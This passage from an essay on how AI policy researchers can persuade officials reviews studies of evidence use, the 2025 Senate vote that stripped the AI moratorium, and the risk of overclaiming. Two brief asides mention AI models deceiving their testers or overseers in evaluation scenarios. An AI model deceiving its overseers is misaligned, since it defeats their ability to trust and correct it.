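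DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. When a city already sends a letter, someone has the job of sending it, so better wording goes out with the next batch. A new letter needs someone to take charge of it, and often nobody does after the trial. City employees whom the researchers asked what would help ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

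Nobody randomly assigned trials to old or new letters, so some hidden difference between them may explain part of the gap. But the gap also appears within single cities, and for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. The finding on evidence is weaker. Adoption rose from 17 percent for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 percent for the third with the largest. But 73 trials are too few to tell whether that rise is real, so it would also be wrong to conclude that evidence made no difference.

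A reminder letter is very different from an AI law, but the result still favours the kind of amendment the security researcher wrote, which expands a report that a state office already receives. A new reporting office would need staff and someone willing to make it a priority.

In this study, knowing and trusting the people who produced the evidence also wasn't enough when nobody had the job of acting on it. The city staff had worked closely with the team for the length of a trial. The researchers could check 15 staff members' memory of the results, and 14 remembered them correctly. Cities that still employed the original contact were more likely to adopt the change (33 percent against 19), but that difference too may be due to chance.

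### What trust does for an official

Suppose a researcher tells a staffer, the afternoon before a markup, that a definition in her boss's bill would cover every university lab that fine-tunes a small model. She can't check the claim herself and has no time to ask anyone to study it. She would like to know whether the researcher is usually right, has a reason to slant the answer, or will post her questions on social media. If she has dealt with the researcher for a year, she has a fair idea of all three. Otherwise she has to guess, and the safe choice is to leave the definition alone.

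A strong CV is some evidence that a researcher is accurate, but not that she is disinterested or discreet. A famous professor may have a company on the side, or may tell a reporter about a call with a staffer. Staffers learn about these qualities from small dealings, such as whether a researcher answers a question by the deadline or admits that it is outside her field. If she doesn't know the answer, giving the staffer the phone number of someone who does probably improves her standing more than another briefing would.

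Researchers seem to know less about how officials see them than about more obvious differences between research and policy, such as timeframes. *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators* (Menendez, Roebuck and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 59 people before and after a training course in Texas that took a few hours. Beforehand, participants rated their knowledge of how policymakers' timeframes differ from researchers' at 3.9 out of 5. They rated their knowledge of the perceptions of researchers that get in the way of trust at 3.4, even though most of them had been in touch with a legislator's office in the previous two years. After the course, both ratings were at least 4.5. Participants rated themselves and there was no comparison group, so the rise may partly reflect having just taken a course on the subject.

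In AI policy, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) argue in *Troubling translation* against the common advice that researchers should simply "translate" their findings for policymakers. They study sociotechnical research, which looks at how AI systems work in the institutions and communities that use them. From two case studies, they conclude that getting such research into AI governance takes meaningful relationships as well as translation. Case studies can show how a relationship helped a finding influence a decision, but not how often findings do so without one. Oduro and Marwick also work at Data & Society, a research institute with a stake in the answer. Its *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative* describes a trust-based network of more than 500 scholars, practitioners and government leaders that the institute helps run and that matches officials with experts.

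### A randomised trial in Congress

One experiment has tested something close to this. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a program that connects congressional offices with researchers on child and family policy. The team randomly assigned both the 96 offices and the 226 researchers to either the program or a comparison group.

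In the program, a trained go-between first met an office's staff to ask what they were working on and what evidence they needed. The go-between then found researchers with the right expertise and introduced them to the staff. The researchers had training in how policy works and in the rules on lobbying, and they weren't allowed to lobby. An office could ask them for a fact sheet, a briefing, a witness or comments on draft wording. The comparison offices in the trial received research-based material that was already public, without the personal contact.

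Over the six months after the program began, the offices introduced 405 bills and resolutions on children and families. The team searched these for signs of research use, such as references to studies, statistics or calls for new research, and found them in 108. The paper reports that 23.3 percent more of the program's offices than of the comparison offices introduced a bill with such language. The program seems to have changed the content of bills without changing their number, since the two groups were equally likely to introduce a child and family bill of some kind.

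It is unclear whether "23.3 percent more" means a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, though either would be a respectable result for a few meetings. About 65 percent of all the offices introduced at least one bill with research language. Assuming the two groups were the same size, a relative increase would mean that about 72 percent of the program's offices did so, compared with 58 percent of the others. A difference in percentage points would put the figures at about 77 and 54 percent.

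In a survey, staff in the program's offices valued research 7 percent more as a way of understanding issues. They didn't value it detectably more as a direct basis for policy or as support for a position they already held.

A bill that only calls for a study counts as using research, and a bill can cite many papers and still be bad. The trial didn't measure whether any of these bills became law or helped children. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that bills with certain kinds of research language were 65 percent more likely to get out of committee. That is only a correlation, and well-staffed offices may be better at both citing research and moving bills. The team that ran the program also evaluated it. AI policy also involves companies with far more money at stake than those involved in most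 child welfare bills.

The trial also can't separate the effect of trust from the effects of the other parts of the intervention. The offices got material that fitted their current work, when they could use it, from people they had met, and any of these could have produced the result. The trial didn't test what happens when a researcher holds friendly meetings but doesn't ask what the office needs.

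Researchers in the program also kept up their level of contact with policymakers and said they knew more about lobbying rules, while those who received only a standard training course became less engaged over the period. This may be largely because the go-betweens did the scheduling and found the openings. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier pilot in which ten offices made 79 requests and about 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours answering them, or about ten hours each.

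### The 99 to 1 vote

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. In the version AI safety advocates sometimes tell as a lesson for researchers, a crucial senator was about to accept a bad compromise, more than a hundred child-safety groups objected, and a legal analysis reached her just in time. News reports support much of this account but also credit other people with much of the result.

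The provision began as a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, inside a very large House bill. According to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, opposition didn't really pick up until after the House had passed the bill. By then, opponents had missed the committee stage and had to win in the Senate.

The Senate was handling the bill under reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority. But the Byrd Rule lets senators object to any provision in such a bill whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aim, and overriding the objection takes 60 votes. A plain ban on state laws would have been vulnerable to that objection, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned it into a condition on federal grants. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. The bill contained $500 million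 in new money for AI, but opponents warned that states which regulated AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion federal broadband program, which gave state officials with no view on AI a reason to care about the provision.

Lawyers who knew the Byrd Rule could challenge the provision without winning any argument about AI. The Institute for Law & AI noted that the text seemed to let private companies sue to enforce the moratorium, which is hard to describe as a necessary condition of a grant to a state. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, nevertheless concluded that Cruz's proposal complied. The article also lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents.

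Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had championed a federal Kids Online Safety Act, and her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of an artist's voice and matters a great deal to Nashville's music industry. On Sunday, June 29, she announced a deal with Cruz. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* reports that the deal would shorten the pause from ten years to five and exempt state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's likeness. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, citing Politico, adds that she agreed partly because she thought the deal would help get her children's bill through Cruz's committee.

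At 9:55 that evening, the Institute for Law & AI published *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), an analysis of the new text. It pointed out that the list of exemptions ended with a condition that a state law must place no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems to be exempt. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. Arnold and Bullock thought a comma before the condition strongly suggested that it applied to everything on the list, and that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely lose their exemption. They acknowledged that other readings were possible, but expected companies to go to court over it either way.

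Supporters of the deal read the text differently. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the new language only clarified the moratorium by naming some examples of the general laws it had always exempted. A court might have agreed, but Blackburn had promised to protect particular laws, and leaving their survival to a court was a poor way to keep that promise.

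Many groups objected on Monday. *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, published by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, quotes a coalition of more than 130 organisations making much the same argument, that these state laws "burden AI systems by design". Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the senators had written the language without its input and released it late at night. That night Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in proposing to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted after four the next morning.

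### What changed Blackburn's mind

The story told as a lesson gets several details wrong. Blackburn had already announced the compromise, not just considered it, which made it harder to back out. The 130 organisations worked on consumer protection and "responsible innovation" as well as child safety, and the committee's collection also includes dockworkers, screenwriters and a road-safety group. Transformer reports that advocacy groups passed the legal analysis to Senate leadership on Monday. Axios and the Associated Press report the argument about a loophole, but neither credits the institute with finding it.

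Other people were pressing Blackburn at the same time. According to Transformer, the podcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly started calling her office. Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025) gives most of the credit to conservatives, including governors, state lawmakers and think tanks, who had campaigned for weeks to weaken support for the ban. Davis said he had also texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral.

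The lopsided vote is a poor measure of how close the fight was. Axios calculated on Monday that if every Democrat voted to remove the provision, four Republicans would have to join them. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, quote Cruz as saying that the measure could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to the deal. Cruz had an interest in saying so, but an opponent of the measure also thought it still had a chance until a few hours before the vote. After the deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to strike the provision.

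Blackburn's explanation concerned both the text and the people it affected. She told reporters there were "problems with the language", and in her statement in Axios' *Blackburn AI pause deal off* (2025), she called it "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". If the drafting had been the only problem, she could have asked Cruz to delete the condition about burdens. But when Axios asked her office whether the two were still negotiating over the text, a spokesperson said she now wanted the whole provision out. It looks as though the groups she had been bargaining for had rejected the deal, and a better clause wouldn't have won them back in a day.

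So the legal expertise probably mattered, but as part of a larger effort. It turned a general dislike of the moratorium into a specific claim that the deal broke Blackburn's promise, and gave her a respectable reason to withdraw. Others might have spotted the same clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also warned about the ELVIS Act on Monday, though it may have learned of the issue from Arnold and Bullock.

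The timing is easier to judge. The vote came about 30 hours after the analysis was published, so even an excellent law review article on the same comma would have come too late. Arnold and Bullock could work that fast because they had already published two commentaries on earlier versions of the moratorium. They also depended on advocacy groups to get the analysis read, because those groups knew which Senate offices to send it to and had contacts there who would take their calls.

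A technical researcher could have made a similar contribution, for example by explaining which state laws would burden AI systems more than ordinary software. She would have needed to fit the explanation on one page, finish it by Monday morning, and have the phone number of someone in the coalition. She would also have had to work with people who opposed the moratorium for different reasons. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, said the opposition that killed the measure seemed to have essentially nothing to do with its author's main worries.

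The vote did not settle the matter. By November 2025, according to UnHerd (2025), technology lobbyists and the Trump administration were trying to put a moratorium into a defense bill, and the bipartisan draft of 2026 would again limit what states can do. The coalition's members therefore still needed to be willing to talk to each other.

### Does this favour insiders?

If officials rely on people they know, they will hear most from those who have the resources to become known. A trade association can keep the same lobbyist on an issue for a decade, while a fellow leaves after a year or two and a graduate student may make only one trip to Washington. ControlAI's briefings spread in the British Parliament through introductions, but introductions favor groups that already have contacts. Scott and colleagues, who run a program built on relationships, say that profitable industries are the large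 drivers of policy decisions.

The moratorium vote partly answers the question. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the measure the top priority for major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and they lost. But the winning side also had insiders, including seventeen governors and someone who could text the president. The vote shows that a broad enough set of relationships can beat money, which is encouraging for coalitions but much less so for a researcher who has a good argument and no allies.

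Staying away from officials on principle wouldn't make access fairer, because they would still have to ask somebody for advice. Legislators interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators to Non-Partisan Research* felt that strong ties with universities would reduce their reliance on lobbyists. One wished academics would get in touch more often, so that "our bill ideas were driven by evidence instead of lobbyists".

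The more promising remedy is to make relationships easier to form and to attach them to institutions. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration lets researchers join an open network and has paid staff find opportunities for them to work with policymakers, so each researcher doesn't have to spend years building contacts. Scott and colleagues intend the openness to counteract gatekeeping over which scientists officials hear from, but it may not, since the staff still help choose who gets a meeting. The Californian legislators unanimously preferred independent research agencies that work for the legislature. Such an agency can keep its reputation for accuracy when a staffer leaves, and it doesn't have to raise money from anyone who wants a bill passed.

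Relationships can also corrupt a researcher's advice. If she has spent two years earning an office's trust, she risks losing it by saying that the office's favourite bill won't work. If she holds back, the staffer, who can't check her advice, may never find out. It helps if she discloses who pays her, gives the same technical answer to offices on both sides of a bill, and advises several offices, so that she can risk annoying one of them.

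## Can a good argument persuade an official?

Many technical researchers enter policy believing that an hour with the right legislator would settle the matter. The belief is partly reasonable, because legislators do decide things they know little about. In an extreme case from 1971, described in Zelizer's *Legislating while Learning* (2018), the Texas House unanimously commended Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control", after a member introduced the resolution as a prank. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the British parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for basic tasks. A researcher who has watched a model deceive its testers knows something these people don't. She may have changed her own mind in an hour, when a colleague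 showed her the results, and she expects an intelligent official to do the same.

Her reasoning follows what scholars of science communication call the deficit model, the assumption that officials decide badly because they lack facts, so supplying facts will change their decisions. Working in research makes this assumption easy to believe. Green-Lowe points out that a good new safety technique mostly spreads by itself, since its inventors want the credit and other engineers want to use it. But a new rule leaves some people worse off, and they may fight it even if they understand the facts.

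Green-Lowe imagines a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for technology. If she divides those equally among 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, or one hour a year for each of 25 proposals. He thinks interruptions cut that hour to 20 or 30 minutes. The numbers are only illustrative, but a staffer with so little time probably won't have time for a 40-slide briefing.

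Newcomers also tend to treat persuading an official as one event, when it covers at least four. An official can pay attention, which may mean only opening an email. She can come to believe the claim. She can support a measure in public, for example by cosponsoring a bill, and she can vote for it. Most experiments on the subject measured only one of these, and success with one doesn't guarantee the next.

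### Attention

One experiment on AI policy measured only legislators' attention (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators, randomly varying the message. Some offices got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others got neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and a comparison group got only basic background on the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they stressed economic and geopolitical competition or ethics.

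An office counted as engaged if anyone there clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the basic message, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent, according to the abstract of the journal paper *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. The difference between the two was too small to conclude that stories worked better. Both figures are relative, so if 5 in every 100 offices had responded to the basic email, between 6 and 7 would have responded to the others.

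Offices in both parties were as interested in competition as in ethics. They were more likely to engage if their state hadn't yet legislated on AI or if their legislature was well staffed. The staffing result is a concern because, as Schiff and Schiff note, the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most.

The result is somewhat reassuring for researchers who distrust anecdotes, since telling a true story didn't reduce attention. But a click can come from a curious intern, and Schiff and Schiff didn't measure whether any legislator formed a new view about AI or acted on it.

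### Belief

How well officials read evidence depends partly on whether they like what it shows. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 954 Danish city councillors. Some saw a small table of invented figures on two schools. At one, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 were dissatisfied; at the other, 47 were satisfied and 9 were not. The second school does better, with 84 percent satisfied, but a hasty reader may choose the first because it has more than twice as many satisfied parents. When the table called them School A and School B, about three quarters of councillors correctly chose the second, and their politics made no difference.

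Other councillors saw the same numbers with the schools labelled public and private. Danish politicians argue constantly about how far to use private suppliers for public services. In this test and a similar one about road maintenance, between 84 and 98 percent of councillors answered correctly when the result suited their views. Among those whose views it contradicted most, between 38 and 61 percent did, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

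Sending more data, which would be a researcher's instinct, may not overcome an official's bias. Baekgaard and colleagues expected that it would, and tested this by giving councillors one, three or five rows of results that all pointed the same way. Councillors' prior views mattered more with five rows than with one when the private provider did better, and the extra rows made no clear difference when the public provider did better. A sample of ordinary Danes showed a similar bias.

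American studies have found officials more open to evidence. Lee (*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, 2021) presented local and state policymakers with established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings were more comfortable for Republicans and others for Democrats. Lee compared officials who saw a finding with those who didn't, and compared the same officials' answers before and after seeing it. Their beliefs and policy preferences moved towards the evidence, whether or not it was welcome. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, found the study nearly perfectly replicable.

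Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* reports a similar experiment with 232 elected local officials on rent control, cash assistance, policing and self-defence laws. Evidence from multiple large studies raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while small studies and anecdotes barely changed it.

These results may be compatible. The Danish councillors had to work out the answer from raw counts, which made it easier to err in favour of their own views, and nobody asked whether they had changed their minds about privatisation. Lee told officials what experts had already concluded. If that accounts for the difference, a researcher should state her finding in a sentence and keep the table for anyone who asks. But an official may accept a finding in a survey, where agreeing has no consequences, and still change nothing she does at work.

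A program's effect and political setting may matter more to officials than how rigorously it was evaluated. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, showed 1,713 local government staff pairs of imaginary program evaluations and randomly varied 15 features of each. Staff were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect than one with no effect. A favourable political setting, rather than an unfavourable one, added 8.9 points, and being able to use existing processes added 5.4. Using a randomised experiment instead of a focus group added 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. Raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2.

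That seems to conflict with the finding that strong evidence persuades and weak evidence doesn't. In the Good Authority experiment, though, the strong and weak messages were different real-world reports, so they may have differed in more than rigour. Spohn and colleagues varied each feature separately, which makes theirs the better test of whether officials care about method. But fewer than 1 percent of the people they emailed took part, and of those who did, over 70 percent leaned Democratic and only 2.5 percent held elected office.

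Their participants also rated studies with large effects as better designed, even when the design was the same. Support for large effects was over ten points higher when they were presented as percentage changes rather than percentage points. For instance, a rise from 2 percent to 3 percent can be described as a 50 percent increase or a one-point increase, and a staffer who hears only the first may not think to ask for the second. So officials are unlikely to discount an exaggerated result the way a researcher's colleagues would.

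Spohn and colleagues also reviewed nearly 16,000 research documents and found that the documents rarely reported political context, replications or cost, all of which officials valued. If a technical researcher is short of time and wants an official to take her evidence seriously, she might add a cost estimate instead of another robustness check.

How much the Danish bias applies to AI depends on whether officials have already taken a side. In 2021 many probably had not. But a study of roll-call votes on state AI bills through 2022 found Democrats and liberals more likely to support consumer protection rules. Chinnu Parinandi, one of the researchers, said in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy* that the data covered 181 bills and was already dated. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and followed debates in three states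 to see what might make AI a partisan issue. The more partisan AI becomes, the more this bias will affect how officials read an AI researcher's chart, as it did with the table about public and private schools.

### Public support

In 2015, Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, tested whether information changes what legislators do in public. He became an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus in a southern state's legislature, prepared material on 16 real bills, and met about 75 legislators. He briefed each legislator on about four of the bills, chosen at random, using a one-page report and around 15 minutes of discussion.

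The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) reports that briefing 20 legislators persuaded about one of them to cosponsor a bill. Each bill came up in roughly 19 meetings, so the typical bill gained about one cosponsor. That is a real effect for a short conversation, but a single meeting usually didn't win a legislator's support.

He went back in 2016 to see whether the information spread among legislators. Legislators there shared offices, so he could compare those whose officemate had been briefed on a bill with those whose officemate hadn't. For every five legislators the briefings persuaded directly, about three more signed on because of a colleague.

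Zelizer reports in his dissertation that the effect was largest on bills that legislators were already inclined to support, which suggests that the briefings mostly removed doubts about what a bill did. Few people oppose veterans' bills, too. Zelizer warns that colleagues' influence may be much smaller on contested or prominent issues, where legislators already know more. A state bill that Meta and OpenAI are lobbying against is very different from the bills he studied.

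Legislators also take positions through what they post. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) describes the SCOPE trial, which randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive research summaries during the pandemic and 1,016 to receive none. Researchers sent up to 75 short emails over a year, each with a one- or two-page fact sheet on a topic legislative staff had been asking about, and answered any replies themselves.

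Legislators who got the emails published 24 percent more posts about COVID-19 that contained research language. That was an estimated 789 extra posts, or about one for every four legislators over 16 months. Most of the sample published no such posts. The team searched for phrases such as "data shows" and didn't check whether the posts were accurate, so some legislators could have learned to sound scientific while being wrong.

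Stories did well in the email experiment, but they have a worse record at persuading officials. In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 623 state legislators to read about childcare policy or to read nothing. One version told the story of a Denver couple who couldn't find affordable care for their two children. Compared with legislators who read nothing, those who read the story were no more supportive of the policies and slightly less willing to discuss them with colleagues, introduce them or ask staff for a brief. The difference in willingness was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale and only just statistically significant, so the evidence that the story didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. A plain argument without the story did no better at raising support.

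The same story had worked on the general public that autumn. Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators may be more sceptical because they use stories strategically themselves, and most of their legislatures had recently dealt with childcare. Liberal legislators also supported the policies so strongly beforehand that their support had little room to grow. A story about facial recognition could get a click from someone who had never thought about the subject, but a legislator who has fought over the childcare budget has already heard stories like Alisha and Jason's.

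### Votes and what information can do

A bill with good arguments behind it can still fail because the state can't afford it. One of Zelizer's 16 bills concerned a state scholarship that stopped after a fixed number of course credits. Students training as military officers took extra classes, so their scholarships ran out a semester or two early. The bill would have exempted those classes. It was good for students and the military, and Zelizer thought it would be popular. It didn't pass because it might have cost around half a million dollars and the state had no spare money. More information about the students' situation would not have solved that problem.

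On many votes, legislators follow a colleague who knows the subject. In the same Niskanen Center interview, the political scientist Christian Fong describes members of Congress who joined a committee in mid-session, when little else was changing. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session. That is a small number among hundreds of votes, but they already agreed 73 percent of the time, so they had few disagreements left to resolve. Although the committee seats weren't assigned at random, this result and Zelizer's findings on officemates suggest that a researcher who can get only one meeting should seek a committee member whom others trust on the subject, even if a more famous legislator is available.

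Information, then, can win attention with little effort. An undecided official can learn from it what a bill does, and a supporter can cite it in public. It is much less likely to persuade an official who already holds the opposite view, and it doesn't fund a program or remove an opponent. Facts seem to help most when they bear on something the official already wants. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration started by asking offices what they needed, and the legal analysis in the moratorium fight mattered to Blackburn because she had promised to protect particular laws.

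Scott and colleagues criticise a one-way "push" of information that ignores what policymakers currently need. Their own trial didn't test whether tailored emails beat a simple push, because the comparison group received nothing. But the criticism helps explain a common failure, in which the researcher supplies facts that the official didn't need. A parliamentarian once told García Martínez's team that if a company's AI system posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it, because "That is what boards are for!" A lecture on neural networks would not have changed that belief. García Martínez recommends asking whether boards always prevent harm, and says most people quickly see that they don't.

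### Who makes the claim

García Martínez describes two ways to open a conversation about extinction. In the first, she says that AI poses an extinction risk. The parliamentarian asks "How so?", and García Martínez then has to prove the claim as a campaigner with no particular standing in the subject. If she starts talking about a superintelligence that escapes control, she sounds abrupt.

In the second, García Martínez says that in 2023 Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". She then hands over the list of signatories, explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run the companies. The parliamentarian reads the list, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates is on it. García Martínez says she was surprised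 too and asked herself what was driving the concern. The official is now curious about the same question and ready to hear the technical explanation.

She makes the same claim about extinction both times, but in the second version she relies on the authority of people the official already has reason to take seriously. That matters to an official who can't check the claim herself and needs something she can repeat. Parliamentarians who back a campaign have to explain why to constituents and colleagues, and "a compelling pitch from nice people" isn't a good enough reason.

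One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met later publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which meant acknowledging that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told her at the start that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded. That rate is impressive, but it doesn't come from a randomized comparison, and the lawmakers who agreed to meet may have been more receptive than the rest. Signing a campaign statement also commits a legislator to less than cosponsoring a bill.

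An advocate can rely on the signatories' authority only so far. Some parliamentarians object that the chief executives are exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investors. García Martínez thinks this is a fair concern, but replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. A harder problem is that the signatories endorsed a single sentence, which doesn't mention licences, audits or any other policy. Altman signed it, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047. An advocate who goes straight from the list of names to her own bill implies support she doesn't have, and an opposing lobbyist may point this out to the official.

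Unlike a campaigner, a technical researcher is the authority on some questions. If she ran the evaluation, she should say so and describe what she saw. She isn't an authority on what a rule would cost a small company or how China would respond, though an official may assume she is. On those questions she needs to cite someone else, and the best person to cite depends on the listener. A member who worries mainly about espionage would probably rather hear from a former intelligence officer than from a Nobel laureate.

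### Quality times power

Green-Lowe argues that good ideas are not enough, because the value of AI governance work is roughly the quality of the ideas multiplied by the power of the advocacy behind them. If that power is zero, the work has no value however good the ideas are, and the field accumulates what he calls "orphaned" ideas, which researchers have vetted but nobody in politics has adopted.

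Suppose a policy would do 80 units of good if it became law, and current advocacy gives it a 1 percent chance of passing, so its expected value is 0.8. Another year of research might improve the policy to 88 units, raising its expected value to 0.88. If the same year spent on advocacy raised the chance to 2 percent, the expected value would be 1.6. In other cases, research adds more. A poor bill worth 5 units with a 30 percent chance of passing has an expected value of 1.5. Doubling its quality would add another 1.5, whereas raising its chance of passing by one percentage point would add only 0.05.

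In practice, a policy's benefit and its chance of adoption often change together, though the example treats them as independent. A stronger measure usually provokes stronger opposition, as the history of SB 1047 and SB 53 suggests. If weakening the first policy from 80 units to 30 raised its chance of adoption from 1 percent to 10, its expected value would rise from 0.8 to 3. A researcher who refines the technical content and leaves the chances to the advocates may therefore be lowering those chances without knowing it.

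Improving a proposal can also make it more persuasive. A credible cost estimate, for example, makes a bill better and easier to defend. Advocacy can also improve ideas, because officials know things that researchers don't, as CAIP found when it talked to people at NIST.

Quality can also be negative, in which case effective advocacy does harm. A rule with a two-in-three chance of doing 30 units of good and a one-in-three chance of doing 30 units of harm is worth 10 units on average. If a study could show beforehand which it would do, advocates could drop the rule in the bad case, and the average would double to 20 without any more advocacy. This is the best argument for doing research before a campaign, but it applies only to studies that could change what advocates ask for, and many papers on AI governance could not do that.

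Green-Lowe thinks the field has far too many researchers relative to advocates. In 2025 he used the websites of relevant American organisations, with some help from LinkedIn, to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. He sorted people mainly by job title and didn't publish the list. He also left out the ten people at CAIP, who were about to lose their jobs. Counting them as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to 1. Some researchers also brief officials, but the ratio was still nearly 3 to 1 after he made what he considered a generous allowance for that. As the head of CAIP he had a stake in the answer, but researchers would still outnumber advocates even if his count were modestly wrong.

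It is harder to say whether three to one is wrong. Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor can make a thousand builders more productive, but in a crew of two, both should be putting up walls. He concludes that there should be more advocates than researchers. The formula alone doesn't support that conclusion. If quality rose in proportion to the number of researchers, and power in proportion to the number of advocates, the best split of those 258 people would be half and half, which would beat the existing split by about 48 percent. To justify a majority of advocates, he has to assume that adding advocates increases power faster than adding researchers increases quality. He may be right, since much of the research he describes doesn't discuss any particular law. But some of it reaches regulators and companies without passing through an advocate, which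 the surveyor comparison leaves out.

He proposes moving as many researchers as possible into advocacy and having the rest work on questions that advocates need answered. The first proposal conflicts with his own view that the best advocates are typically extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers and can quickly tell what they are feeling, and that such people are uncommon among those who chose a life of reading and writing alone. He also expects part-time advocates to achieve less per hour, because they get little practice. The second proposal suits many technical researchers better. If an advocate is meeting a committee's staff on Friday, a researcher can spend the week working out how many companies a draft definition would cover, which can improve both the bill and its chances of passing.

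## How certain should a researcher sound?

Suppose the researcher spends her week on the draft definition and finds that it would cover about 40 companies. The figure depends on a guess about how many firms fine-tune large models, and the true number could be from 15 to 120. The advocate has room for one line in Friday's brief and writes "about 40 companies". The staffer copies it into a memo as "40 companies", and at the hearing a senator tells a witness that the bill affects only 40 companies.

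By then the claim has become an overclaim, though nobody along the way meant to mislead anyone.

### How people trained to hedge end up overclaiming

Researchers learn to hedge because reviewers punish them if they don't. But they usually put the main caveats in a limitations section or an appendix, which a one-page summary leaves out. Some academic hedging is also just politeness. A researcher who writes that her results "may suggest" something often means that they show it. When an editor tells her to halve the brief, she cuts every "may", including the one that expressed real uncertainty.

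Test results are especially easy to overstate. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) write in *Validating Claims About AI* that AI companies often test their models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claim broad abilities such as "reasoning". Safety researchers can overstate risks in the same way. If a model deceived its overseers in 12 percent of test runs in a scenario designed to elicit deception, that doesn't mean it deceives 12 percent of its users. The European Union's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify risk. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that tests that don't measure what matters for safety could reassure regulators about unsafe systems or lead them to restrict safe ones.

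In a meeting, the researcher may also stray outside her subject without noticing. For example, she explains an evaluation she ran herself, and the staffer then asks whether the bill would put American companies behind China's. Saying nothing feels rude, so she offers an opinion she picked up from a podcast. The staffer writes down both answers without noting that only the first is based on six months of her own work.

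Urgency makes this worse. Smith and Cairney, who study how governments use evidence, describe researchers who feel ignored for years and then find officials suddenly interested in everything they do. While that interest lasts, many groups promote their preferred solutions and draw selectively on evidence to support them. A researcher who thinks the next few years will decide how AI turns out has a strong reason to do the same, because she expects a firm statement to be more likely than a careful one to get her a meeting.

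### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for policy analysis that expresses more certainty than anyone could credibly have. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) lists six practices that contribute to it. The AI examples in the table are invented.

| Practice | What it means | How it might look in AI policy |
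|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People generally accept a prediction as true, though it may not be | Every brief cites the same forecast because the other briefs do |
| Dueling certitudes | Different assumptions produce contradictory predictions | One group says a licensing rule would cost almost nothing, another that it would end the industry |
| Conflating science and advocacy | An analyst picks assumptions that lead to a conclusion chosen beforehand | A cost estimate counts only the companies that would find compliance cheap |
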